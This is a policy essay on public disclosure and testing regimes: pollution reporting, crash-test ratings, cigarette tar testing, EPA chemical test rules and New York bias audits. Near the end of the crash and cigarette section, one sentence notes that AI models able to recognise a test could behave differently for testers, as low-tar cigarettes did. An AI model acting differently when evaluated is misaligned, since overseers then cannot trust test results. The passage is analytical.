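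*Public disclosure affects emission rates at fossil fuel-fired power plants* (Muller, 2024) describes a study in which Muller and two colleagues compared plants above and below the reporting threshold. Plants that had to report cut their carbon dioxide emissions per unit of electricity by 7% relative to those that did not. The figure was 10% for plants owned by listed companies and 14% for plants owned by companies in the S&P 500 share index. Shareholder pressure looks like a plausible cause here, unlike in the study by Doshi and colleagues.

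But firms with plants on both sides of the threshold also raised emission rates at their small, unreported plants by 25% to 60%. Muller concludes that these firms systematically moved production to plants the rule didn't cover.

How much this matters depends on how many small plants a firm has. For example, if a firm's large plant generates 1 million megawatt-hours a year and emits 0.9 tons per megawatt-hour, a 7% cut in its emission rate saves 63,000 tons. If the firm also has a small plant that generates 20,000 megawatt-hours at 0.8 tons per megawatt-hour, a 40% rise in that plant's rate adds 6,400 tons. One such plant therefore offsets about a tenth of the saving, and ten offset all of it.

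The shift also affects the 7% estimate, because the rule made some plants in the comparison group dirtier, and the comparison counts their extra pollution as an improvement at the reporting plants. Muller proposes making reporting as broad as possible, which leaves firms fewer places to move pollution but imposes the cost of reporting on smaller sites.

The second programme concerns drinking water. In 1996 Congress required local suppliers to send customers an annual report on contaminants and violations of water standards. Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead studied suppliers in Massachusetts, where only the larger ones had to mail the report to every customer. According to *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure*, they found that violations fell by as much as 40%.

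Customers probably didn't cause this by reading the reports carefully. An EPA review in 2011 found that the public considered them "confusing, misleading, and alarming", and households can seldom change their water supplier. Managers may have feared a public row, or compiling the reports may have helped them notice problems sooner. The reports also compared the water with legally binding limits, so a supplier that exceeded one was admitting to breaking the law, whereas a factory reporting to the Toxics Release Inventory usually admits to nothing illegal.

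### Does disclosure need legal consequences?

*Rethinking Environmental Disclosure* considers the inventory a failure and argues for tying disclosure to legal consequences. Besides the inventory, it bases this argument mainly on two laws that do more than require publication.

California's Proposition 65 lets private parties sue a business that fails to give a required cancer warning. Many companies have removed listed chemicals from their products, which spares them the warning and the risk of a lawsuit. State officials have also used their contact with companies under the law to encourage them to stop using these chemicals.

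The other is the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects. An agency begins with a short assessment. If it predicts significant harm, the agency must prepare a full statement, and the whole process often takes more than four years. The law does not forbid harmful projects, but agencies increasingly add measures that reduce the harm so that they can avoid the further study and delay of a full statement.

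This could be useful to a body without a veto because, even if nobody outside the agency reads a bad result, it leads to a longer, more expensive study. But an agency can avoid the longer study either by improving its project or by writing a short assessment that understates the harm. *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure* acknowledges that the law may therefore encourage limited and skewed information.

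The article is persuasive about what makes disclosure stronger, but it judges the inventory too harshly. It says the inventory had no durable effect on environmental performance, whereas the studies show a decline that was partly real, though nobody can confidently say how much came from publicity and how much from regulation. The article itself calls drinking water reports relatively successful and attributes their effect to decisions inside the suppliers, perhaps out of fear of a public outcry. It also accepts that some firms cut emissions soon after the inventory began, and suggests that many did so because they had to add up their pollution for the first time, an effect that requires no penalty but can happen only once.

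Reporting to the inventory may also have had legal consequences that Congress did not write into it. Li (2023), in *Bureaucratic response to performance information*, found that regulators inspected plants more often under the Clean Air Act after the plants began reporting. Li's summary of the research (2024) gives the increase as 27%, compared with plants that did not have to report.

Inspections increased much more at plants with worse records, which suggests that inspectors were using the data to learn where to look. The increase was not largest in places with high voter turnout and well-educated residents, where people are more likely to complain, as would be expected if inspectors were responding to public anger. A plant manager who expects inspectors to use the data has a reason to reduce emissions even if no neighbour, journalist or shareholder ever opens the database.

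Li's result needs confirmation, because an earlier version suggested the opposite. In that version, a 2019 conference paper titled *Information Disclosure and Regulatory Activities*, Li reported that regulators significantly reduced their activities at plants in the inventory. The two versions may have counted different things, since "regulatory activities" could cover more than inspections. Both findings are plausible in theory, because the data can show inspectors which plants deserve a visit or reassure them that the public is already watching. Inspections also do not guarantee lower emissions.

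### Narrowing the rules

Governments can weaken a disclosure programme without repealing it. The 1986 act lets the head of the EPA remove chemicals from the inventory and change its thresholds. In the mid-2000s the agency planned to reduce how much detail plants had to report. The Center for American Progress' *Toxic Disclosure Should be Expanded, Not Scaled Back* objected that scrutiny gave companies a powerful reason not to pollute. In December 2006 the EPA went ahead and let more plants file a short form that omits the quantities released. Congress reversed the change in 2009.

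Environmental Defense also stopped running Scorecard, and most other groups that had made rankings from the inventory's data gave up similar projects. The law still required factories to report their emissions, but fewer people were making the data usable for residents and reporters.

Greenhouse gas reporting is in more danger. In September 2025 the EPA proposed ending it for most of the industries covered, including power plants. The Department of Energy's figures would still exist, but they did not display firms' emissions on a public website, and Muller's study suggests that firms respond to that display. The SEC has also backed away from rules it adopted in 2024 that required listed companies to report climate risks. It suspended them when opponents sued, and voted in March 2025 to stop defending them in court.

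The government is also withdrawing pollution limits. On September 14, the EPA repealed most of its 2024 limits on greenhouse gases from power plants, and it has proposed to repeal the rest (EPA, 2026). Gardiner (2026) reports in *A hard-won rule to cut chemical plant pollution is being unraveled* that the Trump administration has exempted scores of polluting facilities from a 2024 rule on toxic air emissions from petrochemical plants and is rewriting the rule.

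Plants with these exemptions must still report to the Toxics Release Inventory, but the exemptions may make their reports less useful. The refineries Bui studied became cleaner while they were under strict air rules, and the inspectors in Li's study had a law to enforce at the plants they visited. If the inventory shows that an exempt plant's emissions have doubled, an inspector may have no limit to enforce.

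## What happened when testers published scores for cars and cigarettes?

The Toxics Release Inventory depends on each firm's own estimates, but crash ratings and cigarette tar ratings come from a laboratory that puts every brand through the same test. Anyone can compare the scores. No car or cigarette needed a good score to go on sale. Manufacturers improved their scores in both cases. Cars became safer, but cigarettes stayed about as deadly as before.

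### Crash scores in the United States

In the early 1970s Congress authorised the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to tell consumers how well cars protect people in a crash. Since 1979 the agency's New Car Assessment Program, or NCAP, has crashed new models head-on into a barrier at 35 miles per hour, with belted dummies in the front seats. Instruments in the dummies measure the impact on the head, chest and thighs. Buyers now see the results as a rating of up to five stars.

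NHTSA also enforces minimum standards. In a similar crash at 30 mph, the forces on the dummies must stay below fixed limits, and a manufacturer may not sell a car that fails. NHTSA can also order recalls of defective cars already on the road. NCAP has no pass mark, but it crashes cars at 35 mph, which involves 36% more energy because crash energy rises with the square of the speed ((35/30)² = 1.36).

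According to *Correlation of NCAP Performance with Fatality Risk in Actual Head-On Collisions* (Kahane, 1994), fewer than a quarter of 1979 models would have met the legal limits at the higher speed used in NCAP tests. More than 60% of models from 1986 to 1991 did, although the law did not require manufacturers to meet the limits at that speed.

### Do better scores go with fewer deaths?

For more than a decade, researchers had little success showing that a good score meant a safer car. The crash-test dummies wore seat belts, but too few Americans did for researchers to compare the scores with real deaths. Death rates also depend on who drives a car. Among models from 1985 to 1987, the Chevrolet Corvette had 520 deaths a year per million registered cars and the Volvo 740/760 had 60, mostly because different people drove them. Adjusting for drivers' age and sex doesn't solve this problem.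 The Chevrolet Nova and the four-door Toyota Corolla were essentially the same car, yet the Nova's adjusted death rate was more than a third higher.

Kahane, who worked for NHTSA, got round the problem by studying head-on collisions between two cars, because both cars go through essentially the same impact however recklessly either driver had been driving. He found 396 such crashes in which both drivers wore belts, at least one of them died, and NHTSA had tested both models or near-identical ones. He then used the cars' weights and the drivers' age and sex to calculate how many deaths to expect. When 50-year-old women in 2,500-pound cars collide with 20-year-old men in 3,000-pound cars, his formulas predict almost eleven times as many deaths among the women.

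In 125 of the crashes, one car had recorded more than 56 g on the dummy's chest in the NCAP test, and the other had recorded 56 g or less. (One g is the acceleration due to gravity.) Kahane expected 68.2 drivers to die in the cars with the worse scores, and 80 did. In the cars with the better scores he expected 77.6 deaths, and there were 74. The reduction in risk was therefore

1 − (74 ÷ 77.6) / (80 ÷ 68.2) = 19%

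With a composite score for the head, chest and thighs, the difference was 26%. Overall, Kahane estimates that a driver in a car with an acceptable score was 15% to 25% less likely to die than one in a car of equal weight with a poor score.

He chose the 56 g cut-off and the weights in the composite score partly because they separated safer cars from more dangerous ones in these same crashes, which tends to exaggerate the difference. But the legal limit of 60 g, which he did not choose, gave a reduction of 24% in a smaller set of 92 crashes. The force on the thighs also predicted deaths, even though leg injuries seldom kill. It probably did so because a well-designed car tends to score well on every measure.

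Later studies of other crash tests found similar results. *Relationships of frontal offset crash test results to real-world driver fatality rates*, a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the insurers' organisation, looked at head-on crashes between cars the institute had rated. It found that a driver's odds of dying were 74% lower in a car rated good than in one rated poor, with a margin of error from 28% to 91%. In Europe, Lie and Tingvall (2002) found that cars with three or four stars were about 30% safer in collisions with other cars than those with two stars or no rating. This applied to severe and fatal injuries, but not to minor ones.

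None of these studies can show how much publishing the scores improved car safety. In Kahane's data, the risk of death for belted drivers in head-on crashes was 24% lower in 1987–91 models than in 1979–82 models. Most of the drop had come by the 1983–86 models, which fits the three or four years that manufacturers needed to design a new car after the first scores. But Kahane declined to credit NCAP with all of it, because a federal rule requiring air bags or automatic seat belts also pushed manufacturers to improve. Every car on the American market faced both, so he had no unaffected group for comparison.

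### The Rover 100

According to the AA, a British motoring organisation, the only crash test that European law required before 1997 was a 30 mph frontal crash without dummies. Buyers never saw the results. The British and Swedish governments, motoring organisations and consumer groups then backed a new programme, Euro NCAP, which published its first ratings, for seven small cars, on 4 February 1997. The Ford Fiesta and Volkswagen Polo earned three stars out of four, models from Fiat, Nissan, Vauxhall and Renault earned two, and the Rover 100 earned one.

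Euro NCAP (1997) reported that the Rover's passenger compartment became unstable and its driver's door split apart. The crash pushed the steering wheel back 312 millimetres and the pillar in front of the door back 488. According to the car magazine evo, sales then collapsed, and Rover withdrew the car six months after the results came out. The motoring website Honest John reports that production ended in December, ten months after the test.

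The rating probably brought forward a decision that Rover would soon have faced anyway, although the magazine Auto Express credits it with ending production of the Rover 100. The cars with two stars stayed on sale. The Rover 100 was a revised version of a car launched in 1990, based on a 1980s design, and Rover never replaced it because it expected customers to buy its larger 200 model instead. European regulators were also preparing stricter crash rules, and Euro NCAP noted that the car exceeded the new limits.

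Leading manufacturers attacked Euro NCAP's crash tests, claiming they were so severe that no car could earn four stars. Global NCAP's *Euro NCAP Marks 20th Anniversary Of Life-Saving Crash Tests* (2017) reports that Volvo's S40 earned four stars five months later. That disproved the manufacturers' claim, but it does not show that the ratings changed the car, because Volvo must have designed most of it before anyone had seen a Euro NCAP score.

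Global NCAP also credits the tests with helping to save more than 78,000 lives, an estimate of deaths prevented among people in cars between 1998 and 2015. Because it says only that the tests helped, the claim doesn't show how many of these lives were saved by the ratings and how many by tighter laws, safer roads or other changes in the same years.

### Stronger on the side the tester hit

In 1995 IIHS began rating cars on the moderate overlap test, a frontal crash in which the barrier meets 40% of the car's width. At first only 16% of the vehicles earned the top rating, "good". Eventually virtually all vehicles did, but drivers of good-rated vehicles still died in frontal crashes. IIHS found that about a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured these drivers involved only the front corner of the vehicle, as when a car clips a tree. Such a crash bypasses the main front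 structure, which would otherwise absorb much of the impact.

In 2012 IIHS therefore added a small overlap test, in which the driver's-side quarter of a car's front hits a barrier at 40 mph. Within four years, 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three quarters of these then earned a good rating. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* found that a driver in a vehicle rated good was 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than a driver in one rated poor.

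Some manufacturers had strengthened only the side that IIHS tested. For *Small overlap gap* (2016), IIHS engineers ran passenger-side crash tests on seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings. Only the Hyundai Tucson would have earned a good rating. Three would have rated acceptable, two marginal, and the Toyota RAV4 poor. The RAV4's structure caved in up to 13 inches more on the passenger's side than on the driver's, and its door came open, so a passenger could have been thrown out.

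When engineers removed the bumper covers, they saw that the RAV4 and the Nissan Rogue had different structures on each side. The Subaru Forester and the Mazda CX-5 looked the same on both sides but caved in much further on the passenger's side. IIHS thought their manufacturers had probably used stronger or thicker material only on the driver's side. The other three vehicles had similar structures on both sides.

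Calling this pure gaming would be too harsh, because the driver's side really was stronger, every car on the road has a driver, and IIHS had encouraged manufacturers to start with that side if doing so let them improve more vehicles quickly. But a buyer could easily have assumed that a good rating covered the passenger too, and more than 1,600 front-seat passengers died in frontal crashes in 2014.

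IIHS also repeated its older moderate overlap test on the passenger's side of two of the SUVs, including the RAV4, and both did well. IIHS explained that countries with right-hand-drive cars run that test on the other side, so a manufacturer selling the same model worldwide has to strengthen both sides. Only IIHS ran the small overlap test, and it always ran it on the left side.

The IIHS quickly closed the gap between driver and passenger protection. *10 Cars Pass IIHS' New Passenger-Side Crash Test* reports that it began rating the passenger's side in 2017, and then made a good or acceptable result there a condition of its highest award. In the first round, ten of 13 midsize cars earned a good rating. *IIHS Increases Right Standards for Passengers in 2018 Vehicles* reports that none had a poor or marginal structure, and that the main remaining problem was airbags that failed to protect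 the passenger's head. In a later round, five of seven small SUVs rated good, according to Safe Home Alabama's *Good Ratings for Five Small SUVs in Passenger-Side Small Overlap Crash Test*. These were not all the same models as before, so the comparison is rough, but the award gave manufacturers a reason to protect the passenger too.

### When nearly every car scores well

Once nearly every car has the top score, buyers can no longer use the rating to choose and manufacturers gain nothing by improving further, so the tester needs a harder test. IIHS's *Small car performance is a mixed bag in new side crash test* reports that all 11 small cars tested had earned good ratings in the original side test, but their results varied widely in a tougher version. In 2023, IIHS began requiring good or acceptable results in the new version for its awards.

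A government agency can find it harder to add new tests. In late 2024 NHTSA announced that it would add driver-assistance technologies and pedestrian protection to its ratings, starting with 2026 models. NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program (NCAP) Notice* (2025) postponed the changes by a year. According to Claims Journal (2025), a group representing nearly all the major carmakers had complained that the agency had not published its procedures for the pedestrian crash test. The first results came out in 2026. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Releases First-Ever Pedestrian Safety Test Results* lists 102 models from ten manufacturers that met the criteria.

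A separate pedestrian score gives most car buyers little reason to pay more, because the protection benefits other people. In 1997, Euro NCAP found that none of the first seven cars it tested protected pedestrians well. It now counts pedestrian protection towards the overall rating, so a manufacturer that wants five stars to attract buyers has to protect pedestrians too.

An overall rating can hide a serious fault behind good results elsewhere. A seat failed during a recent test of the MG 3, but Euro NCAP's *MG 3 receives four stars* explains that the car kept its four stars because it did well in other areas. Euro NCAP had no power to order a repair, but it warned the public, urged manufacturers to be more rigorous and promised to review its scoring.

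### The machine that smoked cigarettes

In 1966, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising in the United States, told cigarette companies that they could advertise tar and nicotine figures if they used a standard test and made no health claims. Tar is the particles in smoke other than water and nicotine. Researchers had caused cancer in mice by painting tar on their backs, and most health officials believed that cigarettes with less tar would cause less lung cancer.

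The FTC opened its own laboratory in 1967. The test works like this:

1. A technician puts a cigarette in the holder of a smoking machine and lights it.
2. The machine takes a puff of 35 millilitres, lasting two seconds, once a minute.
3. It stops at a fixed length. For a filter cigarette, this is 3 millimetres from the paper that wraps the filter.
4. A filter pad catches the particles in the smoke, and the laboratory measures the tar and nicotine.

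Tobacco industry researchers had chosen the size and timing of the puffs arbitrarily in the 1930s. The FTC knew that people smoked differently, but no machine could copy them, and the agency wanted figures that let smokers compare brands.

By that measure, cigarettes improved. The sales-weighted average tar figure fell from 21.6 milligrams in 1968 to 12.0 in 1997. In 1968, 2% of cigarettes had 15 milligrams or less, the level at which companies called them "low tar" or "light". The Federal Trade Commission (2007) told the Senate that the share had since risen to more than 83.5%.

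### Holes in the filter

Manufacturers lowered the figures mainly by making tiny holes in the filter, which let air into each puff and dilute the smoke. The testing machine leaves these holes uncovered, but a smoker's lips or fingers can easily cover them.

Even a smoker who leaves the holes open can make up for the air by taking a bigger puff. If air makes up a share *d* of each puff, the puff that delivers as much smoke as an undiluted one of 35 millilitres is

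35 ÷ (1 − *d*)

The National Cancer Institute's *Smoking and Tobacco Control Monograph No. 13* (2001) gives the share of air for several American brands:

| Cigarette | Air in each machine puff | Puff needed to make up for it |
|---|---|---|
| Marlboro | 13% | 40 ml |
| Marlboro Light | 23% | 45 ml |
| Virginia Slims Light 100 | 40% | 58 ml |
| Carlton 100 | 83% | 206 ml |

Across 32 studies, smokers' average puff was 43 millilitres, so most could make up for the holes in a Marlboro Light with hardly any effort. Making up for the holes in a Carlton would take a puff of 206 millilitres, which nobody takes, but smokers could cover the holes or puff more often. Smokers in those studies waited an average of 34 seconds between puffs, compared with 58 seconds for the machine. In two tests at the tobacco company Philip Morris, a smoker drew nearly 1,400 millilitres of smoke from a single Carlton,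 almost five times what the machine would have taken.

Holes were one of several ways to lower the machine's readings. The machine takes only one puff a minute, so it gets fewer puffs from a cigarette that burns faster, while a smoker can puff sooner. Longer paper around the filter makes the machine stop earlier and leaves tobacco under the paper that a person can still smoke.

Smokers compensated because they were addicted to nicotine. Since smoke contains tar and nicotine in a fairly fixed ratio, those who got their usual nicotine also got their usual tar. The National Cancer Institute concluded that people who chose to switch to a lower-yield brand appeared to compensate completely for the lower nicotine.

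The cigarette companies had found that smokers abandoned brands that actually delivered less nicotine, so they designed cigarettes that gave a low reading on the machine but a full dose to smokers. A Philip Morris memo from 1975 reported that smokers got as much tar and nicotine from Marlboro Lights as from ordinary Marlboros. Companies also studied filters and chemical treatments that might have removed some of the poisons, but never developed them into products with proven benefits. Advertising a safer cigarette would have meant admitting that their existing ones were dangerous.

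The FTC could still act against deceptive claims. In the early 1980s it sued the makers of Barclay, whose unusual filter led the machine to record 1 milligram of tar, and a court agreed that the advertised figure was deceptive. In 1995 it settled a case over advertisements suggesting that ten packs of Carlton gave a smoker less tar than one pack of some rival brands. These cases covered only particular brands and claims, and the test kept producing misleading figures for the rest of the market.

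### Did low-tar cigarettes save lives?

Early studies in several populations found that people who smoked filtered or low-tar cigarettes had less lung cancer than people who smoked stronger ones. But many people chose low-tar brands because they worried about their health, so they may also have been more likely to quit later. The studies also usually compared people who smoked the same number of cigarettes a day, which can hide the harm if switching to low-tar brands makes people smoke more.

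The National Cancer Institute gave more weight to what happened as the whole market changed. The American Cancer Society ran two large studies more than twenty years apart. Smokers in the second study used cigarettes with much lower tar figures but had a higher risk of lung cancer, even after adjustment for daily consumption and years of smoking. Changes in how many people smoked could explain the national trend in lung cancer deaths without any benefit from new cigarette designs. The institute concluded that the evidence did not indicate that fifty years of design changes had benefited public health.

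The ratings may even have done harm. Many smokers switched to light cigarettes because they thought them less risky or a step towards quitting, and the companies aimed their advertising at people who were thinking of quitting. Smokers who switched instead of quitting did not make the one change that was certain to reduce their risk.

### Why the tar test lasted so long

The FTC closed its laboratory in 1987 because the equipment needed expensive updating and the industry could supply the same data. An industry laboratory took over the testing. In 1994, the FTC and Congressman Henry Waxman asked the National Cancer Institute to bring experts together to review the method. In 1997, the FTC proposed adding a second round of tests with more intensive smoking, which would have given smokers a range instead of a single figure. The cigarette companies wanted to keep the old test. Health agencies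 asked the FTC to wait because new research had cast doubt on whether lower readings meant less harm.

The FTC lacked the scientific staff to design a replacement and repeatedly asked Congress to give the job to a health agency. In November 2008 it withdrew its 1966 guidance with no new test in its place. All four major American cigarette companies objected, according to the FTC's notice in the Federal Register (2008). Philip Morris warned of a new "tar derby", in which each company would choose its own measurement method. The FTC replied that the existing figures were confusing at best, and told companies to stop using phrases such as "by FTC method".

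The phrase "by FTC method" had given the tar figures in cigarette advertisements more authority than they deserved, much as the food and drug guaranty had done for patent medicines. Philip Morris told the Supreme Court in 2008 that the FTC had required companies to publish the figures, but the FTC had never done so. The FTC's warnings to consumers had to compete with advertisements that seemed to have its approval.

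### Why crash scores worked better

Neither test copied real life closely. Most of the collisions Kahane studied differed from the NCAP test in speed or angle, but the scores still predicted who survived. A crash is over before the people in the car can respond to the car's design, so a stronger structure protects them whatever they do. Smokers, however, respond to a weaker cigarette with every puff, and manufacturers designed their products around that response. A product that behaves differently for the tester than for the user is harder to catch than one that is merely weak on the untested side. AI models that can recognise a test pose the same difficulty.

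Control of the test mattered too. IIHS ran its own crashes and set the conditions for its awards, so it could add a passenger-side test whenever it chose. It published its findings on the seven SUVs in June 2016 and was rating new vehicles the following year. The FTC spent 14 years trying to fix the tar test while the cigarette companies being tested ran the laboratory.

Many people used the scores to choose cars and cigarettes. Cars with better ratings were usually safer, but cigarettes with lower tar figures were about as dangerous as the others, so the figures misled the smokers who relied on them most. Publishing a score helps only if it predicts harm, and someone has to keep checking that it does. Congress ordered the comparison of crash scores with real deaths about 13 years after the first tests, while the FTC asked for an expert review of the tar test only after it had been in use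 for 27 years.

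## Why have some powers to require tests produced so few tests?

The EPA had to justify tests on an industrial chemical in a formal rule that manufacturers could challenge in court, whereas crash laboratories can buy the cars they test. In almost 29 years, the agency ordered tests on 185 of the roughly 82,000 chemicals on its list. New York City's law on hiring software makes testing compulsory from the start, but employers decide whether the law covers them. Researchers who checked 391 employers found 18 published audits.

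### What the EPA had to show first

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 declared that chemical companies should be responsible for producing data on the effects of their products. But a company had to run a test only if the EPA issued a rule under section 4 of the act. GAO's *Chemical Regulation* (2005), a report by the Government Accountability Office, lists what the agency had to establish. It had to find that existing data were too thin to predict the chemical's effects and that testing was necessary. It also had to find one of the following:

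- The chemical may present an unreasonable risk to health or the environment.
- Companies make it in substantial quantities, and many people may come into contact with it or large amounts may reach the environment.

The word "may" meant the agency didn't have to prove harm, but it still needed some evidence of toxicity to use the first ground, and often there was none. In 1998 the EPA looked for six basic kinds of data on 2,863 chemicals that companies made or imported in amounts above a million pounds a year. It found all six for about 7% of the chemicals and none for 43%.

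The second ground required facts about exposure. For a full assessment, officials needed to know how many workers and consumers came into contact with a chemical, whether they inhaled it or absorbed it through the skin, how much, and for how long. GAO's *Toxic Substances Control Act* (1994) gives the example of 2-mercaptobenzothiazole, which manufacturers use to make rubber. Test results suggested that it might harm fetuses, so the number of exposed workers was important. One federal survey put that number as high as 558,893, and another at 2,398.

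Companies had little reason to run the missing tests themselves. A company that learned its chemical posed a substantial risk had to tell the EPA immediately, and in Polinsky and Shavell's model this kind of duty discourages testing. GAO found that companies generally did not test new chemicals voluntarily, although the cost of testing could also explain that.

### Five years to write a rule

GAO's *EPA Is Slow To Carry Out its Responsibility To Control Harmful Chemicals* (1980) describes how the agency went about making a test rule in the early years:

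1. The Interagency Testing Committee, which the act had created, recommended a chemical for testing. The EPA then had one year to start writing a rule or explain why it would not.
2. The EPA wrote standards for how laboratories should run each kind of test. It proposed the first of these in May 1979, two and a half years after Congress passed the act.
3. Staff searched the published research to find out what scientists already knew about the chemical.
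4. The EPA gave public notice that it was considering a rule. It expected to take at least 18 months to get this far, so it planned to miss the one-year deadline.
5. It proposed the rule, considered comments and issued a final version. By its own estimate, more than five years would have passed since the committee's recommendation.
6. The company ran the tests and the EPA analysed the results. If the rule required a long-term cancer study in animals, nine years or more could pass before the agency restricted the chemical.

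Fear of lawsuits added to the EPA's work. The agency tried to review about 95% of everything published on a chemical over the previous 30 to 50 years. For one group of dyes, this meant about 400 searches and 35,000 references. The director of the division responsible thought that reviewing only the last 10 to 15 years would find most of the useful research at about half the cost. Other officials worried that a company would challenge a testing rule by citing a favourable study they had missed, which would force them to propose the rule again.

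The EPA was also short of staff. It had trouble hiring scientists, and in 1979 its reviews of existing chemicals almost stopped because the staff were helping to write test rules. GAO recommended in 1984 that the EPA finish test rules within 12 to 18 months, but later noted that the agency lacked the resources to finish them in a reasonable time.

Two more GAO reports, *Toxic Substances* (1990) and a later *Chemical Regulation* (2013), help to show how the programme developed:

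| GAO report | Time needed for a test rule | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| GAO, 1980 | More than 5 years, by the EPA's estimate | None required |
| GAO, 1990 | More than 2 years on average from proposal to final rule | Complete data on 6 chemicals |
| GAO, 1994 | Up to 24 to 30 months | 30 rules covering 121 chemicals |
| GAO, 2005 | 2 to 10 years | Rules covering 185 chemicals |
| GAO, 2013 | 3 to 5 years, then 2 to 2½ years of testing | Tests required on 34 chemicals since 2009 |

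Comparing 185 chemicals with 82,000 exaggerates the failure, because the EPA believed that only a small share of chemicals were harmful. A fairer comparison is with the chemicals it considered of potential concern. In 1994 there were about 16,000 of these, based on their structure and the amounts produced. The EPA's test rules covered 121 chemicals at that time, less than 1% of that number.

The count of rules also leaves out tests that the EPA obtained in other ways. The agency negotiated agreements with companies to test about 60 more chemicals. Testing under these agreements usually began in less than a year because the EPA did not have to make the findings that a rule required, but it could negotiate only with willing companies. For another 250 chemicals, it formally decided not to require tests, in some cases because companies or others had supplied the data after it began work on a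 rule or an agreement. The threat of a rule therefore produced some information, though GAO does not say how much.

Making a test rule cost the EPA between $68,500 and $234,000. Canadian officials told GAO that the tests their country required for a new chemical cost up to $130,000. Some animal studies cost far more, but the EPA could spend more to order basic tests than a company would spend to run them.

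### A veto that existed mostly on paper

The 1976 act also allowed the EPA to ban a chemical that posed an unreasonable risk, but the agency had to support the ban with substantial evidence and choose the least burdensome rule that would protect people adequately.

The EPA tried to meet this standard with asbestos. It began work on a rule in 1979, reviewed more than 100 studies and concluded that asbestos could cause cancer at any level of exposure. In 1989 it banned almost all products containing asbestos. Manufacturers sued, and in October 1991 a federal appeals court struck down most of the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*. A month later, the court clarified that the ban could stand only for products that nobody was making, importing or processing when the EPA issued it.

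The court wanted the EPA to consider its options one by one, starting with the least burdensome, and weigh the costs and benefits of each. The EPA had not calculated how much risk milder rules would leave, because it thought no exposure was safe. After failing to ban asbestos despite ten years' work, the agency had little hope of banning a chemical with less evidence against it. Rothschild (2024) writes that people long considered the act a dead letter.

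The ruling is only part of the explanation, because the EPA had rarely used the power before 1991. By 1994 it had restricted nine chemicals under the act, all before the court's decision. One reason it used the power so rarely was that it read the act as an instruction to use other environmental laws first, an interpretation that some of its own staff disputed.

A weak veto also makes testing less useful. Even if a test rule produced alarming results, the EPA had to prove that the risk was unreasonable and that no milder measure would be enough. A manufacturer that expected a bad result to lead to a ban would have had a reason to look for a substitute early, but after 1991 the threat of a ban was not very credible.

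### Volunteers and a new law

In 1998 the EPA launched the High Production Volume Challenge, a voluntary programme that asked companies to sponsor chemicals they produced in large amounts and supply a basic set of data on each. Companies agreed to do this for most of about 2,800 chemicals, many more than the agency had covered with rules. However, sponsors could use existing studies or a computer model instead of running new tests. By 2005 the EPA had not settled how to decide which of the chemicals needed closer study.

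About 300 chemicals still had no sponsor in 2005, and GAO counted more than 200 the following year. EPA officials said that compulsory testing was the only practical way to get data on such chemicals. The EPA most needed its legal power against the companies it had failed to persuade, but that power was still slow and expensive to use.

Congress changed the act in 2016. J. J. Keller's *Testing, orders, or consent agreements* explains that the EPA can now require tests by order, as well as by rule or agreement. If the EPA needs data to evaluate a chemical, it no longer has to find a possible risk or large exposure first, though it must explain why it needs the data. An order can remove much of the three to five years that a rule used to take, but the tests take as long as before.

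The amendments also removed the requirement to choose the least burdensome rule. In March 2024, more than three decades after losing in court, the EPA banned chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that companies still imported into the United States.

Congress gave the EPA more work along with these powers. GAO reported in 2019 that the agency now had to evaluate existing chemicals by fixed deadlines and make a decision on every new one. Opponents had already challenged three of its four rules for carrying out the new law. Test orders make it easier to require each test, but officials still have to choose the chemicals, design the tests and read the results.

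### Bias audits in New York

New York City avoided the EPA's original problem when it passed Local Law 144 in 2021, because no official has to show that a particular hiring tool may discriminate before an employer must have it tested. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) explains that employers may not use such a tool in the city unless it has had a bias audit and they have given the required notices. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

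An independent auditor must examine the tool every year, and the employer must post a summary of the results on its website. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group, then compares the rates. If a tool passes 50% of men and 35% of women, the impact ratio for women is

35% ÷ 50% = 0.70

Under a common rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.70 and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply. The law lets the city penalise the use of an unaudited tool but gives it no power over a biased tool that has been properly audited.

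*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) examined whether employers complied. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers as job seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The students and researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about a tool. Among the 267 employers with openings in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

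Most of the employers had hired Cornell graduates, so the sample leans towards professional jobs. The students did not apply for any of the jobs, so they could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants. Neither limitation explains why the students found so few audits, since the law requires employers to post audits publicly.

### Employers decide whether they are covered

The low count does not prove that the other employers broke the law. Some may not have used hiring software at all. Others may have used it in a way that the law does not cover, because the city's rules apply only if an employer does one of these things:

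- It relies on the tool's score alone.
- It gives the score more weight than any other factor.
- It uses the score to overrule a conclusion reached in another way.

A company that gives a hiring software's score 40% of the weight, and an interview and work experience 30% each, needs an audit because the score outweighs every other factor. A company that uses the same software but gives the score and the interview 50% each can conclude that it needs no audit, even though the score counts for more in its decisions, because the score does not outweigh the interview. A factory's duty to report to the Toxics Release Inventory depends on pounds of chemicals, which an inspector can at least try to verify. It is much harder for an outsider to check how much a hiring manager relied on a score.

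Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance". Outsiders can count the employers that have posted audits, but cannot tell whether the rest are breaking the law, because they do not know which employers the law covers. When Consumer Reports wrote to the employers for the study, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. One employer posted an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that its tool fell outside the law.

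The published results also look too good to be representative. Of 386 impact ratios in the reports, only nine were below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8. Several said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues also know of an employer that took down a report with ratios below 0.8. They cannot prove that employers are hiding bad results, but this pattern is what one would expect if they were.

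The law may still have changed some behaviour. One employer told the researchers that it had stopped using these tools for jobs in New York. Applicants for those jobs no longer face an unaudited tool, but nobody has to measure whether the people who replace it are fairer.

The city did little to find out who was complying. Wright and colleagues note that enforcement depends on complaints and that the law does not give the department power to investigate on its own initiative. A job seeker who finds no notice cannot know there is anything to complain about.

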